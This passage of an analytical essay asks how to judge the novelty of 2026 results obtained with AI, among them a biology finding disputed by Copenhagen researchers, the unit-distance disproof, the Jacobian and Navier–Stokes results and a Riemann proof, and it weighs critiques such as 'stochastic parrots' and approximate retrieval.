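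Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years but had not yet published their work. They had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", after the giant viruses in which he first found them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre told the *New York Times* that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had also shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, and he was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on that information.

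Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the ART system. It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them.

According to Recul, Mestre told CNN in October that the two results were "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He now thought it more plausible that the search had depended on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

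Anthropic's statement is about published work and Mestre's is about unpublished work, so they conflict less than the headlines implied and can both be true. If Mestre's account is correct, the pattern was not new to humanity, because at least one group already knew about it. But scientists normally credit whoever publishes first, and Anthropic did. Boden's phrase "so far as we know" allows for the change in the finding's status, since it could reasonably be considered H-creative until Mestre spoke up.

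The match with the Copenhagen work is weak evidence that the finding had leaked to Claude, because both groups were looking at the same viruses. The repeats are part of the DNA next to the gene, and one agent wrote that it could see them "by eye". Anyone who examined that stretch of DNA would have had a good chance of noticing them, even without Mestre's drafts. The case for a leak would be far stronger if the agents had used the word "jumbotron" or repeated a mistake from the drafts, but none of the reports mentions anything like that.

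Mestre could largely settle who knew first by publishing dated drafts. His worry about training is much harder for an outsider to investigate. Anthropic could search its training data for the team's terms and gene names, and let an independent auditor repeat the search. Another test would be to run the same survey with a model whose training data ended before the team first discussed the enzymes with Claude. But Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that the team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years, so a model old enough to rule out exposure to the team's conversations would probably be too weak to do the survey.

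How much people directed the work is also in dispute, and Anthropic's own documents don't settle it. Its announcement limits the scientists' part to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's technical report, which says that the search ran "without human intervention" but that in a second phase the human authors "directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". These statements are compatible if the discovery was complete when the search ended. Even then, people had decided what to search for. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. An expert who writes a prompt can supply part of the idea, like the adult who talks to Boden's twelve-year-old.

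Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". Nobody knows what the system does for the virus, and Anthropic's scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it is for. This objection is about the finding's value, and it would still apply if Mestre had announced the repeats first. But biologists noticed the repeats in CRISPR years before anyone understood them, and few would now call that observation unimportant.

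### What it takes to refute each claim

Finding one earlier person who had an idea is enough to refute the claim that nobody has had it before, just as finding one training document that contains it is enough to refute the claim that the model has not seen it. The first claim is much easier to refute in practice, because anyone can search the published literature, while usually only the developer can search the training data.

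A reader who finds the offhand remark from 1981 can show, without access to Google's computers, that the answer to problem 1089 was not new to humanity. To show that it was not new to Gemini, she would also have to establish that the training data contained the paper or something derived from it. To show plagiarism and not just exposure, she would have to establish that the model drew on it, which requires influence tracing or retraining.

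An idea that nobody has ever had cannot be in the training data, so every H-creative idea is also P-creative. If a thorough literature search finds no earlier source, that is some evidence that the idea is new to both humanity and the model, and nobody has to inspect the training data. If the search does find a source, the idea is not new to humanity but may still be new to the model. This is why the rediscovered Erdős problems are so hard to classify, even though the mathematical status of their answers is clear.

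A model's training data can include private text, such as conversations with scientists, and this text could contain an idea that no literature search would find. Developers also pay experts to write problems and solutions for training, and much of that material is never published. A search that finds nothing is therefore better evidence that a result is new to readers of the literature than that it is new to the model.

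How much an empty search proves also depends on who would have noticed an earlier source. For an obscure question, a few hours of searching by people outside the field prove little, as the Gemini team discovered when its count of novel results fell from nine to five and then to four. An empty search proves more for a famous conjecture, because an earlier proof would have made its author famous and thousands of mathematicians would know about it.

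## Mathematics proved with AI in 2026 as a test of the criteria

Each of the five best-known results that people obtained with AI in 2026 settled a famous question, so a forgotten earlier answer is very unlikely. The answers were new to humanity and, unless unpublished work leaked, new to the models too. It is still unclear how new they were in structure, since a new proof may consist entirely of familiar methods. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) summarizes the first four results, and Anthropic announced the fifth in December.

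| Month | Result | Computer check |
|---|---|---|
| May | Points in the plane can have far more pairs at distance 1 than Erdős conjectured | 14,831 lines of Lean |
| July | The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | Checked in Isabelle, another proof assistant |
| September | A fluid pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time | About 230,000 lines of Lean |
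| November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | About 17 million lines of Lean |
| December | Some operators on Hilbert space have no invariant subspace | A formal version passed proof checkers |

Four of these are constructions, which show that something exists by building it. Only the Riemann proof shows that a pattern holds without exception.

### Points at distance 1

The May result is the easiest to assess, because mathematicians have published a readable account of it. The problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 unit apart. A row of points has n − 1 such pairs and a square grid has about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found that a finer grid has more.

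In a grid of whole-number points, the squared distance between two points is a² + b², where a and b are their horizontal and vertical differences. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Changing the signs and order of these pairs gives 16 points at distance √65 from any point far enough from the edge. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √65, those 16 points are at distance 1, whereas a point in the original grid has only 4 neighbors at that distance.

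The extra neighbors come from factoring whole numbers in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. There, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair can give (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which correspond to the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of choices. But the primes get larger, so the grid has to grow, and the number of neighbors rises more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, even n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make it rise as fast as a fixed positive power.

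An internal OpenAI model disproved this by keeping the primes fixed and enlarging the number system. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains a simplified version in a few pages. It uses number systems called number fields, chosen so that the prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors, with f as large as we like. The number of choices then grows exponentially with f, without larger primes. Each number in such a system has f complex coordinates. The proof takes the numbers whose coordinates all lie within a fixed range and plots just one coordinate of each as a point in the plane.

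Suppose there are at most A^f points, and an average point has at least B^f neighbors at distance 1, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. Then the average number of neighbors is at least n^ε, where

ε = log B ÷ log A

If A were 1,000 and B were 2, ε would be about 0.1. The conjecture fails because ε does not shrink as f grows. In the simplified proof ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but OpenAI (2026) reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since raised it to 0.014.

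Most of the proof's ingredients were old. In the 1960s Golod and Shafarevich showed that suitable number fields of unlimited size exist, and mathematicians had since used such fields to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the proof that assumes only two earlier theorems without proof, both needed to show that the number fields exist.

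Alon and colleagues identify one new ingredient, letting the size of the number field grow without limit. Sawin explains why people had little reason to try this. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number field and take more and more points from it. This gives Erdős's bound again for every choice of field, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size and failed. He had also thought of letting the size grow, but says this is "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

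People supplied the question and did much of the later refinement. OpenAI gave the model a collection of Erdős problems, and says it was a general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex. The model had used many primes, and Sawin simplified the argument to use one. Outsiders can't check every detail of this history, because OpenAI published only a "rewritten summary" of the model's reasoning, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

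Mathematicians differ on how original the proof is. In the account, Arul Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". He says that fixing the primes and varying the field is familiar in some parts of number theory, but that using an infinite tower of fields is much less common, especially for a problem in a fixed number of dimensions. A column from the Mathematical Association of America gives the model less credit. It says the model applied approaches mathematicians had already explored, and that its crucial contributions were to assume Erdős was wrong and to keep going.

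These descriptions are compatible. The proof combines known parts in an unfamiliar way and includes a step that experts would not have expected to work. It did not need a new concept, so it is not transformational in Boden's sense. But the phrase "known approaches" makes the achievement sound more routine than it was, because applying the known approach in the obvious way gives nothing new.

The model also failed to cite closely related work. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that if a person left out such citations, mathematicians would assume that the person hadn't known of the work and had found the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a model that is "in some sense" familiar with all of it. Victor Wang thinks the published summary probably shows that the model used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. The conclusion was new to the model even though it had already seen some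 of the main ideas.

### How many hints would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, another of the mathematicians, proposes a way to grade such proofs. Imagine an expert who can't find a proof, and give her the shortest series of hints that would let her reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction then takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

The term 2^k appears because she could do without the hints by trying every possible series of k bits. There are about a million series of 20 bits, which a patient searcher might get through, but about 10¹⁸ series of 60 bits.

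For the unit-distance problem, Gowers's first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This gives one bit to someone who thinks the conjecture equally likely to be true or false, but an expert who thought it 95% likely to be true would gain about 4.3 bits from learning that it was false. The second hint would be to go back to Erdős's grid and generalize it. A third, from Sawin, is to try number fields of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. The expert might need a few more, but Gowers's impression is that the list would be fairly short. He suspects that Guth and Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a much longer list, because it used several surprising ideas.

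Gowers acknowledges that this estimate is informal, but it fits what the others say. Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and they had worked on it for as long as they spent studying the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to assemble them. Thomas Bloom lists what a single mathematician would have needed: a serious interest in the problem, a willingness to try to disprove it, faith in other number fields, and enough knowledge of the relevant theory. If one good mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four.

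Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. A construction may therefore be weaker evidence of deep insight than a general proof. Gowers would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. He also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected.

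### Two more counterexamples

The Jacobian conjecture was that any polynomial map with a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant has a polynomial inverse. The determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, so it leaves the area of every small region unchanged. Its inverse is also a polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²).

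Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in July that he and Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample, a map of degree 7 on three-dimensional complex space. Its determinant is constant, but it sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. Researchers verified the original counterexample within a day, and Terence Tao published an explanation. Liu notes that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

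The formula is certainly new, but we can learn little from it about how anyone found it. Two people could arrive at the same map, one from a new theory and the other by adjusting coefficients, and the check would be identical. To judge whether the method was new, we would need the record of the work, including which suggestions came from Alpöge.

The December result is also a counterexample. An operator on Hilbert space is a linear transformation of a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had long asked whether every bounded operator must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators without such a subspace decades ago, but on other infinite-dimensional spaces. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs one on Hilbert space. The Spanish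 mathematics site *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that an internal model found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it. Mathematicians have had only a few days to compare it with the older constructions, so it is too early to say how much of the method is new.

### Where the Navier–Stokes ideas came from

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in finite time. Mathematicians call this blow-up. In September OpenAI released a proof that a smooth flow can break down if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.

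If a force is allowed, one can choose almost any flow and calculate the force that would produce it. But a flow that blows up normally needs a force that blows up too, so the difficulty is keeping the force smooth. According to Scientific American, a blowup with a smooth force solves the prize problem as written, though many experts picture it without a force. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for that version, but they have not yet released the numerical part.

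The strategy of using a force came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had published blow-up results with rougher forces. According to Quanta Magazine, the strategy differed radically from the methods most mathematicians were using, and both OpenAI and a rival team relied heavily on it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

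The rival team was Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster says that on August 15, with help from language models, they obtained blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. According to Live Science, he alleges that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted the same method. He said the word "forced" was "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else working on that approach.

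Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that its effort began on September 1, after its researchers heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The company then set an internal model to work on the remaining problems, with roughly 10,000 agents and a budget in the millions of dollars. Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's Codex. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the reply that his prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system "in any way, including training".

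Even if the reply is entirely correct, it doesn't settle where the ideas came from, because people can pass on a hint without passing on a document. On Gowers's measure, a searcher who hears a rumor that someone has solved a problem already learns that the effort is likely to succeed. After Bloom and others used techniques like those in the unit-distance proof to settle another Erdős problem, the sum-product conjecture, he told *New Scientist* that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

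The word "forced" would have been a much bigger hint, because it would have ruled out most of the approaches other mathematicians were trying. Originality therefore depends more on whether OpenAI's staff knew that word and gave it to the model than on whether the model had trained on Buckmaster's prompts. The full instructions to the agents, with dates, would settle much of that question. The use of a force is not by itself evidence of copying from Buckmaster, because the strategy could have come from the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

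On either account, the basic strategy was not new to humanity. OpenAI's system added an argument that made it work for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force, which the strategy's inventors had not managed to do. "If it's done, that will be a big surprise for us," Córdoba told Scientific American.

### Riemann and the map of fields

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the zeros of a certain function, and it implies that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of the value given by a known formula. When x is a trillion, the formula is off by 38,263, while √x is a million. Alpöge announced in November that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

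Alpöge says he worked out two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem, and that Claude then did much that he could not have done. He says the proof descends from Stepanov's method for an analogous problem. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by finding a polynomial that has each solution as a zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts M times, there are at most d/M solutions.

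Ordinary whole numbers offer no obvious way to make a solution count many times. Ideas from the simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to look for a similar effect in a chain of theta lifts, which are a known tool for carrying functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a million for numbers up to a trillion. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians. Applying a known operation to its own result far more times than anyone has before is one of the more modest kinds of structural novelty, at least in theory. Here it seems to have been the step that made the proof possible, which suggests that a modest kind of novelty can still be very hard to achieve.

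Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. In March, by Zador's account, Tao said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, five weeks before the problem was solved, he said that AI still couldn't touch it and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

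Tao was clearly wrong about the date, but his March remark allowed for two possibilities. A proof that uses only known mathematics might still connect areas in a new way, and a map by the neuroscientist Zador gives some evidence about this. Zador used Claude to compare five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI (Riemann and Navier–Stokes) and three found by people, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The map divides mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers, then assigns each step of a proof to a field. The Riemann proof scored highest on both of Zador's measures. It covers 12 fields, and in 29% of the cases where one step uses another, the two steps belong to different fields.

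The figures are rough, and Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that a program generated them. The program assigned every step in a Lean file to the same field, based on the names of the file and its results. For two of the five proofs, it had only the file names. Five proofs are also too few to show how AI proofs differ from human ones in general, especially as they answer different kinds of question. A proof of 17 million lines may involve more fields partly because it is so long.

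The map also counts a link between fields even if someone has made it before. Number theorists have used Fourier analysis for well over a century, so a step that joins those two fields would raise the 29% without being original. Testing Tao's second possibility would require checking which links in the proof do not appear in earlier papers.

### Is a proof found by search original?

Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by examining far more positions than a person could. On this view, finding a proof is a search through possible arguments, and a model trained on every field can search more widely than any mathematician. Some people conclude that such a proof isn't original, because the machine merely tried everything.

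No machine could have tried every possible sequence of steps. If a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. If 10,000 agents each tried a million sequences a second for a week, they would try about 6 × 10¹⁵, a negligible fraction. A system that succeeds must reject nearly all the possibilities without trying them, and a sense of what is worth trying is a large part of what mathematicians mean by insight. Shankar, who studied the summary of the unit-distance model's reasoning, says that the model went through a vast array of ideas quickly but developed the crucial one methodically.

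People search too. Johannes Kepler tried several other curves, including an egg-shaped one, before he found that Mars moves in an ellipse, and nobody considers his discovery less original because of the failed attempts. Search shouldn't disqualify a discovery, because a mathematician who finds a proof after many failed attempts deserves as much credit as one who gets it right the first time.

A better argument for discounting some searches is that people who specify what to search have already done part of the creative work. In 1976 Appel and Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map by having a computer check a long list of cases. They had reduced the problem to that list themselves, so the original thinking was theirs. Liu makes a similar point about later systems that propose candidates within a narrow space people fixed in advance, while a program scores each one.

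This argument doesn't apply to the unit-distance proof if, as OpenAI says, nobody told the model to look at number fields. It applies partly to the Riemann proof, because Alpöge chose the approach. Whether it applies to Navier–Stokes depends on what the agents were told. Knowing who set the limits of a search is therefore more useful for judging novelty than knowing how large the search was.

Gowers's measure suggests that a system can make up for a missing 20-bit hint by trying many approaches, but probably not for a missing 60-bit one. If models succeed mainly by trying many approaches and drawing on wide reading, we would expect them to keep solving problems with short series of hints and to fail on the others. The Riemann proof is not clear evidence against this, because Alpöge supplied some of the hints and nobody has measured how many more Claude had to find. According to Liu, Anthropic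 reported days after the unit-distance announcement that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. That would fit a short series of hints, particularly if the model already had the first one from the news that the conjecture was false.

### Proofs that people don't yet understand

Some critics accept that the results are correct but deny that AI has solved the problems. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and use. In the past, a proof was normally both, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without grasping the ideas behind it. They argue that a real solution needs both, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had so far given mathematicians an answer but not a solution. They make a similar case in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*,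 arguing that people should be able to share and understand proofs.

This objection is about value more than novelty. A proof can contain a new idea that nobody has yet understood. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) says that AI proofs may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas" but are often so messy and badly motivated that they are awful to read. He thinks an impenetrable solution is barely progress, because a solution's value lies in what people learn from it.

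The objection also applies far more to some of the five results than to others. The unit-distance proof meets De Toffoli and Duede's standard, since nine mathematicians digested it within weeks and others have used similar techniques. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it has improved our understanding of geometry. It shows that number theory has more to offer than people suspected, but it provides no powerful new geometric tool. The Riemann proof is much further from meeting the standard, though mathematicians have started work on it. On December 1, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater for a talk by the number theorist Jack Thorne (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

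Tao published both *After Math* and Cohn's essay on his blog, along with a more hopeful essay, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026). Guillen recalls Bill Thurston's view that mathematicians not only prove theorems but also absorb them and find new uses for them. Guillen calls this digestion and says it makes the next breakthroughs possible. Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample is an example of digestion.

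Guillen allows that a model's output can contain a new idea. He describes language models as a cultural technology, which lets people use what others have accumulated, and concludes that mathematicians should take communal pride in such an idea. He finds support in Buckmaster's tribute to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The unit-distance proof also fits this view well, since it depends on theory that number theorists built over decades for other purposes.

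But the community's contribution can't fully explain a proof. Every mathematician relies on earlier work, and we still distinguish those who see a new use for it from those who don't. Number theorists had known about the towers of fields for about sixty years and geometers had known about the problem for eighty, but nobody the two were combined only when the model did it. Guillen's argument is a good reason to share the credit widely, but it doesn't show that the combination was old.

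### Criteria written before the results

In April 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues wrote that there was still no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except by searching a space that people had fixed in advance. The unit-distance proof appeared the following month. They had also proposed ten criteria for an agent that discovers mathematics autonomously, so the year's results can be compared with a standard that nobody could have adjusted to fit them.

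The results meet the criteria that concern proving. The models worked in an open-ended mathematical language and produced proofs that others could verify, and independent experts judged some of the results important. Several other criteria concern choosing what to prove. The agent should propose its own theorems and definitions, pick out the few that are interesting, explain why it chose them and develop a research program. It should then be able to add its discoveries to what it knows and repeat the process indefinitely. None of the five results tests these abilities, because people had posed all five questions, most of them decades earlier.

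Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit-distance proof, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through lists of problems. OpenAI did this on a much larger scale in October. Liu reports that the company released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that about half were unverified at the time. Releasing results in bulk like this is very different from selecting a few discoveries and explaining why they matter.

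Mathematicians report using AI more often to construct proofs than to formulate problems. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) examined 32,944 papers posted between March and August and found 1,225 whose authors disclosed using AI to construct proofs, but only 146 whose authors disclosed using it to formulate problems. These counts depend on what authors chose to disclose and on a language model's reading of the papers. The gap may also reflect what people ask for more than what the models can do, since a mathematician who already has a question needs a proof.

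In the same survey, 329 of the named open problems that authors described as fully resolved turned out true and 181 turned out false. This weakens the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples. Most of these problems are far less famous than the five, and the authors' descriptions are not independent checks, but the tools they used could evidently prove general statements.

Barkeshli and colleagues name two final tests of mathematical discovery. One is to solve an open problem, such as a famous conjecture, which AI had done several times by December. The other is to discover a concept that either helps to solve such a problem or opens up many new directions. The use of similar techniques on the sum-product conjecture comes closest to passing the second test, but people reused a way of combining existing theory there, not a new definition. The Riemann proof may contain a concept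 that passes, since Alpöge calls one of its ideas new and shocking. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest measuring such a concept by how much people use it later, so nobody can tell until mathematicians understand the proof well enough to borrow from it.

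## Whether claims of creativity and of parroting use incompatible standards

Someone could say in December 2026, without contradicting herself, that a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and that it is still a stochastic parrot. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which coined the phrase, used it mainly to make a point about meaning, and a proof can be new whether or not its author meant anything by it.

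### What "stochastic parrot" meant

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* uses the phrase "stochastic parrot" at the end of an argument about communication. People in conversation keep track of what the other person knows and intends, and use this to work out what is left unsaid. According to the paper, a language model has no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind. Its text seems coherent because readers interpret any fluent text as if somebody had meant it.

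In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3, a model released in 2020, was asked about a Russian mercenary group and wrote a detailed biography of its leader that included a seat in parliament and command of a battalion in Chechnya. The paper objects that such text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for whether it is true, not that the model copied it.

A text or a proof can therefore be new and still be parroting in this sense. Lean can check a proof about primes without understanding what a prime number is, and a correct proof doesn't by itself show that whatever wrote it understood the subject.

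But the definition also describes how the text is put together, and evidence about novelty is relevant to that part. The n-gram results are consistent with haphazard stitching of short phrases, but such stitching can't explain a long proof in which every step has to be valid, because almost all ways of combining the steps would fail.

The paper says a model can't have communicative intent because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This reason has also become weaker, since developers now train models on conversations and reward them for answers people find helpful. Whether this produces anything like an intention is debatable, and counting n-grams or checking theorems won't settle it.

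*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the critique is refuted on some readings and valid on others because nobody defined it clearly. That is a little unfair to the 2021 paper, whose definition is fairly clear. The confusion comes from the slogan "stochastic parrot". Real parrots repeat what they hear, so anyone who knows only the slogan will take it to mean copying.

### Approximate retrieval

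Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes a stronger claim about novelty. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls what models do "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns exactly what was stored in it, whereas a model reconstructs a likely answer word by word, mixing its sources. Kambhampati grants that this makes models very good at suggesting ideas, but denies that it amounts to reasoning.

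His main evidence comes from Blocks World, a standard planning problem in which the solver has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. GPT-4 found a correct plan about 30% of the time. When his group renamed the actions and objects but kept the problem the same, GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, while ordinary planning programs had no trouble. The test resembles the one in which researchers replaced "hedgehog" with "bahufowu", and is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words.

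Kambhampati's work is weaker evidence of a difference between models and people. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule had been broken. Nearly three quarters chose correctly when the rule was about beer and the legal drinking age, but none did when the same problem used letters and numbers. Kambhampati also compares models with programs guaranteed to find a valid plan, and most people would fail that comparison too.

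His reference set is the whole web, which he calls "our civilizational knowledge". His test for sameness is loose, because an answer can count as retrieved even if nobody wrote it down, as long as the model assembled it from things people did write. He is stricter about process, and counts a correct guess as reasoning only if the solver can also show from first principles that the guess is right.

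This combination makes the claim hard to refute with results. Kambhampati says that if extra training on planning problems improved a model's plans, the training would only have turned planning into retrieval. He compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which once tested reasoning and now mostly tests whether the candidate has read lists of interview questions. The comparison works well for questions with published answers but badly for the unit-distance problem, since nobody had an answer to it.

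Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Kambhampati kept his hypothesis after the unit-distance result, though he also said "We are in wondrous times". He now places what models do between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He says the long text a model writes before its answer works like mumbling to jog the memory.

Several experiments support part of this. His group replaced the correct reasoning steps in a model's training examples with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal task. In another study, strings of dots worked about as well as written reasoning. A third found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by some open models had minimal effect on their answers to math questions. These results give good reason not to treat the written steps as a record of how the model got its answer. They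 do not show that it retrieved the answer, since a model could reason in a way that its text doesn't describe, just as people are often wrong about how they had an idea.

Kambhampati's view also fits some of the year's successes. He has long recommended letting a model propose solutions and having a reliable program check them, which is roughly how people use models with Lean. The unit-distance proof fits his view less well. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model had reasoned as a person would, and that people don't use Lean when they reason. If so, the model rejected its own bad ideas without an outside checker. Kambhampati's 2024 essay gave reasons to doubt that models could do this reliably.

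### Imitation, innovation and results

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues describe language models as a cultural technology, as Guillen does, but make a different sceptical claim. For a 2023 paper, Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and models which they would use to draw a circle without a compass: a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot's round base works better. The models were good at saying which object goes with a compass, but generally worse than young children at choosing the teapot.

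Here the reference set is what people usually say and do with familiar objects, and any use that departs from it counts as new. Gopnik and her colleagues also care about process. They think children innovate because children explore the world and revise their beliefs to fit what they find, whereas models learn to imitate what people have written. The paper's title ends with "(yet)", and newer evidence bears on that qualification. GPT-6 Astra had to experiment to learn the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is a kind of exploration, although only in small artificial worlds.

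Bubeck's affirmative claim uses yet another standard. He told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than about why they can do it. By that standard, a theorem is new if no published result proves the same statement, regardless of how the model found the proof. Bubeck and Kambhampati can therefore agree that the unit-distance result is new, even though they disagree on most other questions.

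Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gives a practical reason to care about how a model reaches its answers. If a model is right for the wrong reasons, we can't tell when it will stop being right. This matters a great deal for medical advice but little for a proof that a computer has checked. It is a concern about trust, though, and an untrustworthy method can still produce something new.

### Four cases

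The table compares four outputs by the meanings of "new" that people use when they argue. "The poem" means any competent poem that a model writes on request.

| | A competent poem | Erdős problem 397 | Erdős problem 1051 | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording? | Almost certainly | Probably, apart from the formula | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Result or idea new to the model? | Unknown | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, unless unpublished work leaked |
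| New to humanity? | As a text, yes; as an idea, probably not | No | Apparently | Yes |
| New structure? | Usually not | No | Old method, new theorem | Known tools used in a new way; perhaps a new concept |
| Correct or good? | A matter of taste | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Who chose the task? | The user | People | People | People |
| Did the model intend anything? | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

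Some disagreements disappear once both sides say which row they mean. A user who calls the poem original because the words are new can agree with a critic who calls it stale because the conceit is old. Two people are also both right about problem 397 if one says that the model solved a problem listed as open and the other says that the answer had been around since 2012.

The same is true of a skeptical description of the year's mathematics. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorted most of the results up to August into counterexamples and "novel applications of known techniques". Both kinds of result are new to humanity but don't need a new technique. Problem 1051 belongs in the second group. The Riemann proof, which came later, may belong there too, since its main tools were known. An enthusiast could accept all of this and still consider the Riemann proof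 the most important of the century.

We still do not know whether Aletheia had trained on a solution to problem 397, but Google could search the training data for one. We also do not know whether the Riemann proof contains a new concept, and more evidence may not be enough to settle that, because people also have to agree on what counts as the same concept. The last row is the same in every column, since a critic who says that models cannot be creative because they intend nothing would say so about both a limerick and the Riemann proof. No output could change her mind, so she and an enthusiast who points to new results are arguing about different things.

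### Do people pass the same tests?

Defenders of models often reply that people also recombine what they have read. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls a related mistake "anthropofabulation", in which researchers judge animals against an exaggerated idea of what people do. If originality meant owing nothing to earlier work, Shakespeare would not count as original, since he took most of his plots from other writers.

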